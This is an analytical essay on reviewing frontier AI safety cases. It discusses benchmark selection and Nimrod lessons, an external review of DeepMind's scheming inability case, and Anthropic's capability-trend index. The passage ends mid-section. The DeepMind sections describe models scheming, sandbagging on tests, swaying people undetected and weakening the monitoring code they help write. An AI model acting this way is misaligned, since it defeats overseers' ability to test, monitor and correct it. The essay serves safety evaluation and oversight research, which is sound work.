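# Checking AI safety cases when benchmark and comparison choices are undisclosed

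## What a safety case is and where benchmark choices enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, military aircraft and oil platforms. Since about 2024, researchers and AI companies have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A company that wants to release such a model tests it, compares the results with some standard and argues from the comparison that the risk is acceptable. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An outsider checking the argument can see the scores the company published, but often can't see how many other benchmarks it ran, why it chose that standard of comparison, or how hard it tried to get the model to perform well.

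### The parts of the argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives a system has to meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The paper treats a system as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe, so a gap in the evidence counts against the developer.

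*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning in a safety case using a notation of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "the AI system cannot help cyberattackers". An argument connects a claim to narrower claims. The top claims tend to be vague, so they are narrowed until evidence, such as a test result, an expert's opinion or a development log, can bear on them directly. A defeater is a reason to doubt one of these steps. The developer has to answer it or accept it as remaining risk.

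Goemans and colleagues rely mostly on two kinds of argument, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts. For example, there is no unacceptable cyber risk if neither conventional nor novel attacks pose one. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar, so "the model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails this set of vulnerability-finding tasks". Benchmarks enter a safety case through substitution. The substitution holds only if the tasks and test conditions resemble those in the real world, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

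Much of what AI developers publish is less structured than a safety case. A system card is released with a model and reports its capability and safety tests. A risk report assesses the risk of a developer's models and reaches a conclusion. Both serve the purpose of a safety case, because they present test results as reasons to think the model is safe to use, but the reader often has to supply the steps between the results and that conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asks developers to provide a structured case so that reviewers don't have to piece one together from a paper, a model card and scattered supporting documents.

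### Nuclear power, defence and the Nimrod

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Under the older approach, a regulator prescribed technical requirements and the manufacturer showed that it had met them. With a safety case, the operator must instead argue that it has reached a goal set by the regulator. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) trace the spread of safety cases through six British industries, including civil aviation, and find that accidents drove much of it. For example, the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led to a formal requirement for safety cases for offshore installations. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its procurement in 1996 and later required them for military aircraft.

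The standard warning comes from one of those aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and had cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. That inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found the case "riddled with errors" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the inquiry's finding that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a box-ticking exercise. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety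 Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that 40% of the listed risks, including the fatal one, were still open or badly mitigated when officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint session.

He called the result "paper safety". He said people wrote such cases to show that a platform was safe, when they should have been looking for what might make it unsafe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same hazard in AI, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A developer assembling a case for its own model is trying to reach a particular answer, and that biases the judgement of even honest people.

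How much weight to give one crash is debatable. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, complains that a well-known critique of safety cases relies too heavily on the Nimrod, but concedes that nobody has rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work. Haddon-Cave himself calls them invaluable when people use them properly. Feakins and colleagues raise a concern that may be more serious for AI. An aero-engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made over years, and the tests before release are one of many parts of the argument. Frontier AI developers tend to write their justification at the point of deployment and base it largely on testing having found nothing alarming. Their argument therefore depends far more on the tests, and so on whoever chose them.

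### From a test score to a decision

The template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument: the model is safe, even without safeguards, because it lacks a capability needed to cause the harm. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One claim beneath it is that the model could not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacks on critical national infrastructure. The choices are easiest to see by starting with the score, at the bottom of the argument.

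Nobody can test a model on a real power grid, so the evaluators use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden string. Somebody has to pick the test items, and one defeater listed in the template is that evaluators under commercial pressure could favour tasks the model does badly on. Somebody also picks the benchmark basket, the set of benchmarks whose results the developer combines or cites. The template has two suites, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. A model that is excellent at discovery but very poor at exploitation gets a middling average, which hides its skill at discovery from readers even though an attacker with a partner skilled at exploitation could use it. A large basket can also hold less evidence than it seems to. For example, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of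 Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks an earlier Google DeepMind case, lists among its defeaters that two of the claims rest on the same method of proxy testing.

Then the evaluators run the test. The result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and computing budget they use to bring out the model's best performance. Developers want a high score on an ordinary benchmark and have every reason to try hard, but this is a rule-out evaluation, where they want a low score and a half-hearted effort helps their case. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep revising prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains flatten out, but a score alone doesn't show whether they did.

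The number of runs can matter as much. A model that solves each task on one attempt in five scores 20% when single attempts are counted. If a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Which figure is relevant depends on whether an attacker can fail nine times and still try again. The model may also have several variants, such as snapshots from different points in training or versions with and without safeguards, and the published score may belong to one that was never released to the public.

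A score means little without a comparator, which may be another model, a human group, an earlier period or a threshold. In the template, the evidence has to show that the model did not beat the apprentice baseline. To set that baseline, the developer needs to know how well apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search, either by testing some or by asking experts to estimate. Goemans and colleagues admit that volunteers in a study may lack the motivation of real attackers. If the volunteers make little effort, the baseline falls and the model looks more dangerous than it is. Recruiting unusually good apprentices raises the baseline and makes the model look safer. The choice of comparator can also change the impression a result gives, since a model can score below the apprentices and still score twice as high as last year's model.

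Developers also drop benchmarks and single tasks, often for good reasons, such as a faulty task or a benchmark that has become too easy to separate one model from another. It matters whether the developer fixed the rule for dropping them before it saw the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 18 of 40 tasks and the apprentices solve 16, which puts the model over the threshold. The developer then removes eight tasks as faulty. The model had solved six of these and the apprentices two. The model now has 12 of 32 and the apprentices 14 of 32, so the model falls under the threshold, although every published figure would be correct.

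The time window is also a choice. A test measures what the model can do on the day of the test, but users keep finding better prompts and tools afterwards. An illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of such expected improvement, plus some further training, and requires a new safety case once the model exceeds that allowance. When a developer argues from a trend, the trend line's start and end dates affect its slope.

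The last step in a safety case goes from threshold to decision. Many developers have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that names capability thresholds and the precautions required when a model crosses one. Buhl and colleagues argue that staying under a threshold is not enough, because the developer must also justify where it set the threshold. In their sketch, unacceptable risk means a chance of at least one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a number because, they argue, nobody can yet connect test scores to a probability of harm, and a number would suggest rigour that does not exist. They seem right, at least for now. Without such a number, the last step, which the board or regulator acts on, is a judgement.

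Small doubts along this chain can combine into substantial doubt about the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method for judging how much confidence a safety case deserves, to a seven-component fragment of the cyber template. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them have to hold. If all of them have to hold, a reader who is only 80% sure that the developer chose the tasks fairly can be at most 80% sure of the conclusion, however strong the other components are.

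### Withholding and selecting

Non-disclosure is the absence of information. Selective reporting means publishing some of the results obtained, chosen in a way that favours a conclusion, whether or not anybody intended it. A company that publishes nothing about its biology tests but lets an outside assessor read every result has disclosed very little, but it has not reported selectively. Selective reporting can also occur alongside detailed disclosure, as when a company publishes every task, prompt and transcript from three benchmarks but leaves out the two on which its model looked dangerous. A reader who has only the published document cannot tell whether the missing information would have weakened the company's conclusion.

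Developers can have legitimate reasons for withholding details. If a test measures whether a model can help make a biological weapon, its questions and marking scheme contain some of the knowledge it tests for. Publishing a benchmark also tends to ruin it, because the tasks get into the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory (contamination). Details of elicitation, computing budgets and model variants are trade secrets that would help a rival. Sujan and colleagues note that safety cases in older industries are usually confidential too, though independent assessors in those industries typically examine and challenge them.

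Concerns about hazard and contamination justify hiding the benchmark tasks, but they are poor grounds for hiding how many benchmarks the developer ran, when it ran them, or what rule it used to drop one. Those details would not help anyone culture a pathogen or let a model memorise the answers. A developer can cite trade secrecy to withhold more, and this is harder to dispute because the developer itself decides what would help a rival.

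### What a reviewer can ask, and with what access

A reviewer can put four questions to a safety argument, and a good answer to one of them settles none of the others.

- Are the figures right? In the invented example they are: 12 of 32 is 37.5%, and anyone with the task results could confirm it.
- Does the evidence support the claim? Correct scores on capture-the-flag tasks may still say little about attacks on a power grid. This question is about the substitution, and a reviewer can often make headway on it by reasoning alone.
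- Was the evidence selected? To answer this the reviewer needs to know about results that are not on the page. The usual signs of a bad argument may all be absent, with true figures and relevant tests, and the inference still fails because of how those results came to be the published ones.
- Is the conclusion true on other grounds? A weak argument can have a true conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* makes this point about its own defeaters: many would be fatal to an inability argument standing alone, but matter less in a case that relies mainly on controls around the model. The Nimrod shows the danger in leaning on this question too early, since 30 years of flying looked like excellent other grounds.

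How much a reviewer can check depends on which of three levels of access they have. With only the published documents, they can check whether the figures agree with one another and judge whether the tests are relevant to the claim. They will find at most hints about how benchmarks and comparisons were chosen, such as a benchmark that is reported for one model but missing for the next.

Confidential documents can include the full list of tests, the raw results and the internal debate over where to put a threshold. A reviewer needs this access to check how the reported results were selected, and even then has to take it partly on trust that the list is complete. The public has to trust the reviewer, who may not be free to repeat what the documents contain.

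A reviewer who can run tests on the model can reproduce the developer's figures, try harder at elicitation and add tasks that the developer never saw. This is the strongest check on the scores, and it can produce new evidence about the conclusion. It does not reveal which tests the developer ran and left out. A reviewer with the model but without the records might show that the conclusion is false without learning whether anyone had selected the evidence for it.

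Reviewers who have access to a safety case may also fail to scrutinise it. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ (extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*), but the fatal risk was still not caught. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process and overlook the substance. He quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

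## Reviewing from published documents: Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The paper contains a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had launched that March. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Nearly a year later, a small outside team reviewed the safety case. Like most readers of safety cases, they had little more than the published documents to work from.

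### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind argues that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its aims conflicted with DeepMind's. It does not try to show that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder. This inability argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around overseers without their noticing, and situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about one's own deployment and use them.

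If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and DeepMind only has to be right that one of the two abilities is missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader is 80% sure the model lacks stealth and 80% sure it lacks awareness. If errors in the two judgements are independent, the reader can be 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% sure that at least one ability is missing. But a single fault could spoil both sets of tests. For example, the model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. If that is the main worry, the reader's confidence should stay much closer to 80%. Testing for two abilities also helps only if both are necessary for severe harm. If a model could do severe harm without stealth, poor results on the stealth tests wouldn't show that it was safe.

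To support the claim about stealth, DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cited other researchers to support the claim about situational awareness.

DeepMind then built five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests. In the stealth tests, the model pursues an assigned objective while a person or monitoring system might catch it, and its performance is compared with that of humans. In the situational awareness tests, the model must notice something about its own setup and act on it. DeepMind counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as solving two of the stealth tests and two of the situational awareness tests. The case relies on these tests as proxies for real sabotage, just as a cyber case built on capture-the-flag challenges relies on them as proxies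 for real attacks.

### The reviewers and Assurance 2.0

Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and five colleagues released their review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in April 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists it for that year. Six people each worked on it about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Phuong clarified what the top claim meant before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers note that METR, an evaluation organisation, had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

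They used the Assurance 2.0 method, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) designed partly to counter confirmation bias in people who write safety cases. Each step of reasoning should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the broader claim must be true if the narrower claims are. Any extra assumption this requires becomes a separate claim in the case. Evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. Writers also have to search for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. In their earlier work on confidence, Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeaters: those that contradict a claim, those that cast doubt on the quality of the evidence, and those that break the link between evidence and claim.

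Bloomfield co-invented the method, so the paper's conclusion that it worked well is not independent. The reviewers also report that many of their objections were already evident on a first, unstructured reading, which they did a week after studying the method. The later steps seem to have helped them develop objections more than find new ones.

### What the claim covers

The reviewers first noted that the headline claim covers any severe harm, while most of the paper concerns harm through scheming. The headline also says "could not", but the abstract says "almost certainly incapable". The paper does not define severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described incidents of severe harm as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to set the threshold. The reviewers thought DeepMind had to set one. Since it had not, they chose their own: losses above $1 billion,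 more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment". That could mean deployment to Google DeepMind's staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Google Cloud. The danger from a scheming model is very different in the two settings.

The paper also left unclear whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included the software around it. The reviewers therefore wrote their own system model, a description of what a realistic deployment would contain. It has eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who approve the work. The reviewers say DeepMind's tests cover only the language model. This is slightly overstated, since in many of the tests the model works as an agent with access to a computer's files, and the reviewers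 themselves say "mainly" elsewhere. But they are right that the rest of the system can supply what the model lacks. For instance, a model that could not work out where it is running can find the answer in its instructions or in notes from an earlier session.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months. During those months it would be trying to make its models more creative, better at planning and better at acting on their own, and these skills also contribute to stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observation would make it invalid.

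### Whether severe harm needs both abilities

The reviewers next identified four risk pathways by which an internally deployed model could lead to severe harm. A misaligned model could weaken the monitoring or testing code it was helping to write, leaving a gap for a more capable successor to exploit. Staff could rely on AI until they no longer understood their systems well enough to control them. A misaligned model could cause severe harm directly. An employee could also give a model too much access by mistake.

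Over-reliance and employee error can both lead to severe harm even if the model has neither of the abilities that DeepMind tested. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, both are relevant even though neither is scheming.

They also looked for historical counterexamples to DeepMind's claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single change got through ordinary controls.

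The CrowdStrike outage contradicts the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, and nobody at CrowdStrike had to hide a bad intention. A saboteur would need some stealth to make a harmful change look innocent, but the accidents cast doubt on how much stealth that takes. It might take only enough to pass off one bad update as routine, which is far less than the most skilled humans are capable of.

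DeepMind labelled its evidence on oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. DeepMind also claimed expert consensus that situational awareness is necessary and cited two works, one of which also discusses alignment failures that don't require it.

Two of the reviewers then went through every step of the argument looking for defeaters. They listed 20 and marked ten as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. For example, DeepMind had noted that a model might act too fast for its overseers, that economic pressure might weaken oversight, and that its tests might be too hard or too specific. This is unusually candid for a developer. But DeepMind then said the case would hold for the near future, and didn't estimate the risk that these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

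### How much the test results count for

Confirmation theory is the part of philosophy that studies how strongly evidence supports a claim. Its central idea is that evidence supports a claim only if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. A common measure of support is the likelihood ratio, P(e | c) / P(e | not c), which is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if c is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

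The narrow claim is that the model lacks the skills these particular tests measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model would fail the tests with probability 0.9 if this claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The ratio is 9, so a reader who started at even odds should be 90% sure of the claim after the model fails. The broader claim, about deployment, is that the whole system, with its tools and memory, lacks the ability to scheme. The model would still fail with probability 0.9 if this claim is true, but it might fail with probability 0.6 if it is false, because the system could get the ability from components that the tests left out, or because the model was sandbagging. The ratio is then 1.5, so the same test results should make the reader only 60% sure.

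The reviewers' written verdicts followed a similar pattern. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They gave the same two verdicts for situational awareness. They thought two of the five stealth tests gave real support to DeepMind's claim, because a model with strong stealth should have done much better on them. They thought two others were, if anything, weak evidence against it. The fifth was hard to interpret, because a model that was merely bad at planning would also fail it.

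The reviewers also found that the eleven situational awareness tests overlap, and they count them as about three distinct tests. Nine require the model to notice and remove the same kind of obstacle in its setup, and the other two each test something different. According to Barrett and colleagues, adding a second piece of evidence, E2, to a first, E1, multiplies confidence in a claim, C, by P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1). If a model that fails one test is almost certain to fail the next, both probabilities are close to 1 and the second failure adds almost nothing.

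The difference can be large. If each failed test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eleven independent failures would have a combined ratio of about 86, and a reader who started at even odds would end up about 99% confident. Three independent failures would have a combined ratio of about 3.4, and the same reader would end up 77% confident.

The reviewers published categories, ranging from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of numbers. They gave three reasons: the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlap, and the real disagreement is over whether the tests measure the right thing and carry over to deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby also advise against numbers in most cases, and cite a study in which all 12 methods for calculating confidence could produce implausible results. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes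 a simpler approach of reporting the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found, but doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add.

The categories seem the right choice here because the result in the example above depends on whether a probability is 0.1 or 0.6, and nobody has measured it. Even so, the two reviewers who did the weighing found it valuable for structuring their thinking but found its outputs "not directly useful".

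### Counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument against a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write it, and compare this to computer security, where the defender has to close every hole because the attacker needs only one. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, in which they argue that DeepMind has not justified saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm, but do not predict that it will.

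DeepMind accepted that sandbagging could have lowered the test scores, but the reviewers found no measures against it. A model aware enough to recognise a test of its awareness could fail on purpose, and might have a motive to. A failed test therefore shows that the ability is missing only if the reader already has some reason to think the model wasn't hiding it. The reviewers add that safety-critical industries typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can establish such a low probability by testing a system only from the outside.

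Another counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in, or how they would shut the model down. The reviewers point out that in one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. In the last counter-case, the reviewers object that the evidence covers only the product and leaves out the organisation, such as how it controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from tampering, and decides who can stop a deployment.

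The argument about oversight is the most damaging, because DeepMind's conclusion depends on that premise and readers can see from the paper that it has little support. The one-in-a-billion standard is a weaker objection to this case, since no test results, however good, could justify any developer's deployment by that standard. Readers can't fully check the counter-cases either, because the reviewers prepared detailed versions of two of them, with diagrams, but left these out to keep their paper short.

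### What the open tests made checkable

DeepMind released its tests as open source, and much of the review's best criticism depended on this. Only someone who can read the tasks would know that nine of the eleven are variations on one problem, which makes a score of two out of eleven look like a broader failure than it is. Outsiders can also see what counts as success, judge whether a task resembles sabotage, and run the tests on later models. Anyone with access to the same version of Gemini 2.5 Pro could have checked DeepMind's figures, but the reviewers list no test runs among their steps, so they did not confirm the figures.

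The published tests do not show how DeepMind chose these sixteen. It may have drafted others and dropped them, for good or bad reasons, and the released code would not show this. The code also does not explain the choice of pass mark or show how well the human participants represent skilled saboteurs. DeepMind acknowledged both limitations, calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and saying the human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt".

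The results for the next model show why a record of such choices matters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers to five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests, but its summary gives the new model's scores as 1 of 4 and 3 of 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 2 of 5 stealth tests. If it solved the test that is now missing, it scored 1 of 4 on the rest, the same as the new model. If it failed that test, it scored 2 of 4, and the new model has done worse. The test may be missing for a mundane reason, such as a fault in the test, but a reader can't tell from the totals whether stealth has declined or stayed level.

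### Missing documents and controlled disclosure

The reviewers had to do without much of what they would expect to see in an established safety-critical industry. They lacked:

- a statement of which decision the case was meant to support;
- a description of the deployed system, its users and its oversight;
- the threat modelling that DeepMind cited as evidence;
- a hazard log, recording each danger with its causes and severity, and targets for reducing each risk;
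- evidence of how well human reviewers and monitors perform in practice;
- an estimate of the remaining risk, with reasons for accepting it;
- DeepMind's own view of how confident it was and where the argument was weakest.

Some of these may exist inside the company. The reviewers say only that DeepMind did not publish them with the paper.

They accept that developers may have to keep infrastructure layouts, details of monitors, security settings and proprietary tests private. In that case, they say, the developer should state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access to it. Reviewers should get deeper access when the stakes of the decision are higher, much as car and aircraft makers work to graded assurance levels. The argument's structure, assumptions and thresholds should be public, along with at least part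 of the evidence.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists its full recommendations to developers in an appendix. It recommends that they disclose each evaluation's design, prompts, tools, success criteria, model version, the origin of the thresholds and human baselines, and any measures against sandbagging. It also recommends that they state what evidence would overturn the conclusion and which changes to the model would invalidate the case. Reviewers should ideally be able to run tests themselves, or at least see representative logs and examples of failures and near misses.

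This would answer many of the questions the reviewers had to guess at. But the list does not explicitly include a record of tests the developer ran and left out.

### Whether the case was a research exercise

The published review contains no reply from DeepMind. An obvious reply could be that the reviewers judged a research paper by the standards of a deployment decision. The reviewers say that they applied those standards, and that they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

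Some evidence supports the objection. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released the model in late March without a safety report, so the public release came before the paper. In its September 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind called its approach to misalignment exploratory. Two months later, in the Gemini 3 Pro report, it restated the argument about stealth and situational awareness but called research on this approach nascent. It also said it did not tie the results to explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

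The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case. The Gemini 3 Pro report also lists the stealth and awareness scores beside those for cyber and biological risks. It states that the model had not reached the critical level in any of these areas and concludes that the model was acceptable to deploy.

If the case was research, the complaints about missing hazard logs and risk targets are much weaker, but the criticisms of the tests still apply, because nine near-identical tasks are weak evidence whatever the paper was for. Readers would then also need to know what the decision was based on instead. DeepMind describes these tests as an additional way of assessing misalignment risk, alongside tests of how well its models do machine-learning research. One sentence stating the purpose of the case would have cleared this up without revealing anything hazardous or commercially sensitive.

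The review also came too late to affect any decision about the model. By April 2026, the four months that DeepMind had allowed for successors had long passed and Gemini 3 Pro was out. The reviewers had worked from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but the company dates version 3.1 to 17 April, days before the review appeared. For Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, Google DeepMind describes safeguards that monitor the model's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary. A safety case built on such safeguards would need evidence of how often the monitors catch misbehaviour, and tests of the model's abilities can supply only part of that.

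## An index built on unpublished benchmarks: Anthropic's capability trend for Claude Mythos Preview

Anyone can read the tasks behind DeepMind's stealth scores. Anthropic disclosed much less in April 2026, when it described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced a measure of how quickly the company's models were improving. The measure combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, into one score per model. Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for dangerously fast AI research, but it couldn't publish the most direct evidence it cited for this conclusion.

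### What the index was meant to rule out

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the automation of research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. The company fears a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger while the loop is still weak.

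Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold. If Anthropic hired more researchers and bought more chips, its models might improve twice as fast without coming any closer to it. Benchmark scores can't separate these causes, so Anthropic first measures overall acceleration, using the index as a rule-out evaluation. If the trend line is straight, Anthropic argues that it can be "reasonably sure" AI isn't causing any acceleration. If the line bends upward, it has to investigate the cause.

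The straight line is less reassuring than it seems, because overall progress could hold steady if AI contributed more while something else, such as growth in computing power, contributed less.

Anthropic needed a new rule-out test because Mythos Preview passed nearly all the research tasks in the old one.

### How many benchmarks become one score

Anthropic adapted its method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind, which funded the study. They wanted to compare models across many years, which no single benchmark allows. Two early models would both score 0% on research-level maths problems even if one was much better than the other, and two recent models would both get nearly everything right on an old common-sense test.

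Their solution resembles item response theory, a statistical approach to exams that estimates how able the candidates are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Here the models are the candidates, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, from 0 to 1.
- C_m is the capability of model m.
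- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b is the slope of benchmark b, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability rises. It depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Researchers can't observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so they use a computer to find the values that best reproduce the scores they have. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairings. The method can still place two models on the same scale when they have no benchmark in common, provided that other models and benchmarks link them.

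The index assumes that one number can describe a model, which the researchers admit is false. For example, Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. When a model's results are this uneven, its capability score depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

A hypothetical model scores 73% on a coding benchmark and 50% on an image benchmark, both with difficulty 2 and slope 1. Its capability is 3 judged on coding alone and 2 judged on images alone, and the best fit to both scores is 2.47. Adding a second coding benchmark with the same 73% score raises the fit to 2.64, while adding a second image benchmark with the same 50% score instead lowers it to 2.31. (This holds the difficulties and slopes fixed, whereas a real fit would adjust them too.) On Ho and colleagues'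 scale, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap between 2.64 and 2.31 equals about seven months of progress, even though every benchmark score is correct.

Even the number of benchmarks depends partly on labelling. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the fit, even though the questions are the same.

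### Anthropic's version

Epoch AI uses this method for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic made its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the external ones, so Anthropic warns readers not to compare AECI scores with public ECI scores.

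The difference in scale doesn't affect measurements of acceleration, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same number, leaves the ratio between two rates of progress unchanged. The mix of benchmarks does matter, but readers of the card can't see it. Anthropic correctly says the method is reproducible from public scores, but nobody outside the company can reproduce the AECI results without the internal scores.

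Anthropic also had too few hard benchmarks. It found that most were below Mythos Preview's level, and near the top of the S-curve a tiny difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of capability, while going from 98% to 99% takes 0.7, more than a year's progress on Ho and colleagues' scale. Easy benchmarks therefore provide little information about how capable such a model is. Its index score depends heavily on the few hard ones, so Anthropic reports wide error bars for it.

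### Where to break the line

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' AECI scores against time and keeps only the models that set a new high. It then picks one of these models as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

The choice of breakpoint can determine whether the rate of progress appears to have more than doubled. In an invented example, four models score 100, 104, 108 and 114 at months 0, 6, 12 and 15. For simplicity, each period's line joins its first and last scores. With the break at month 12, the earlier line gains 8 points in 12 months, or 0.67 a month, and the later one gains 6 points in 3 months, or 2 a month, so the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 3.0. With the break at month 6, the earlier line still gains 0.67 a month, but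 the later one gains 10 points in 9 months, or 1.11 a month, and the ratio falls to 1.67.

Now suppose a different basket gives the last model 111 and leaves the other scores unchanged. With the break at month 12, the later line gains 1 point a month and the ratio drops from 3.0 to 1.5. A three-point change in one score halves the ratio because the last window is so short. If the last score could be wrong by three points in either direction, the ratio could be anything from 1.5 to 4.5.

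Anthropic's real ratios have a similar spread. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview, and reports ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises the findings, transcribes the underlying rates from the legend of Anthropic's chart:

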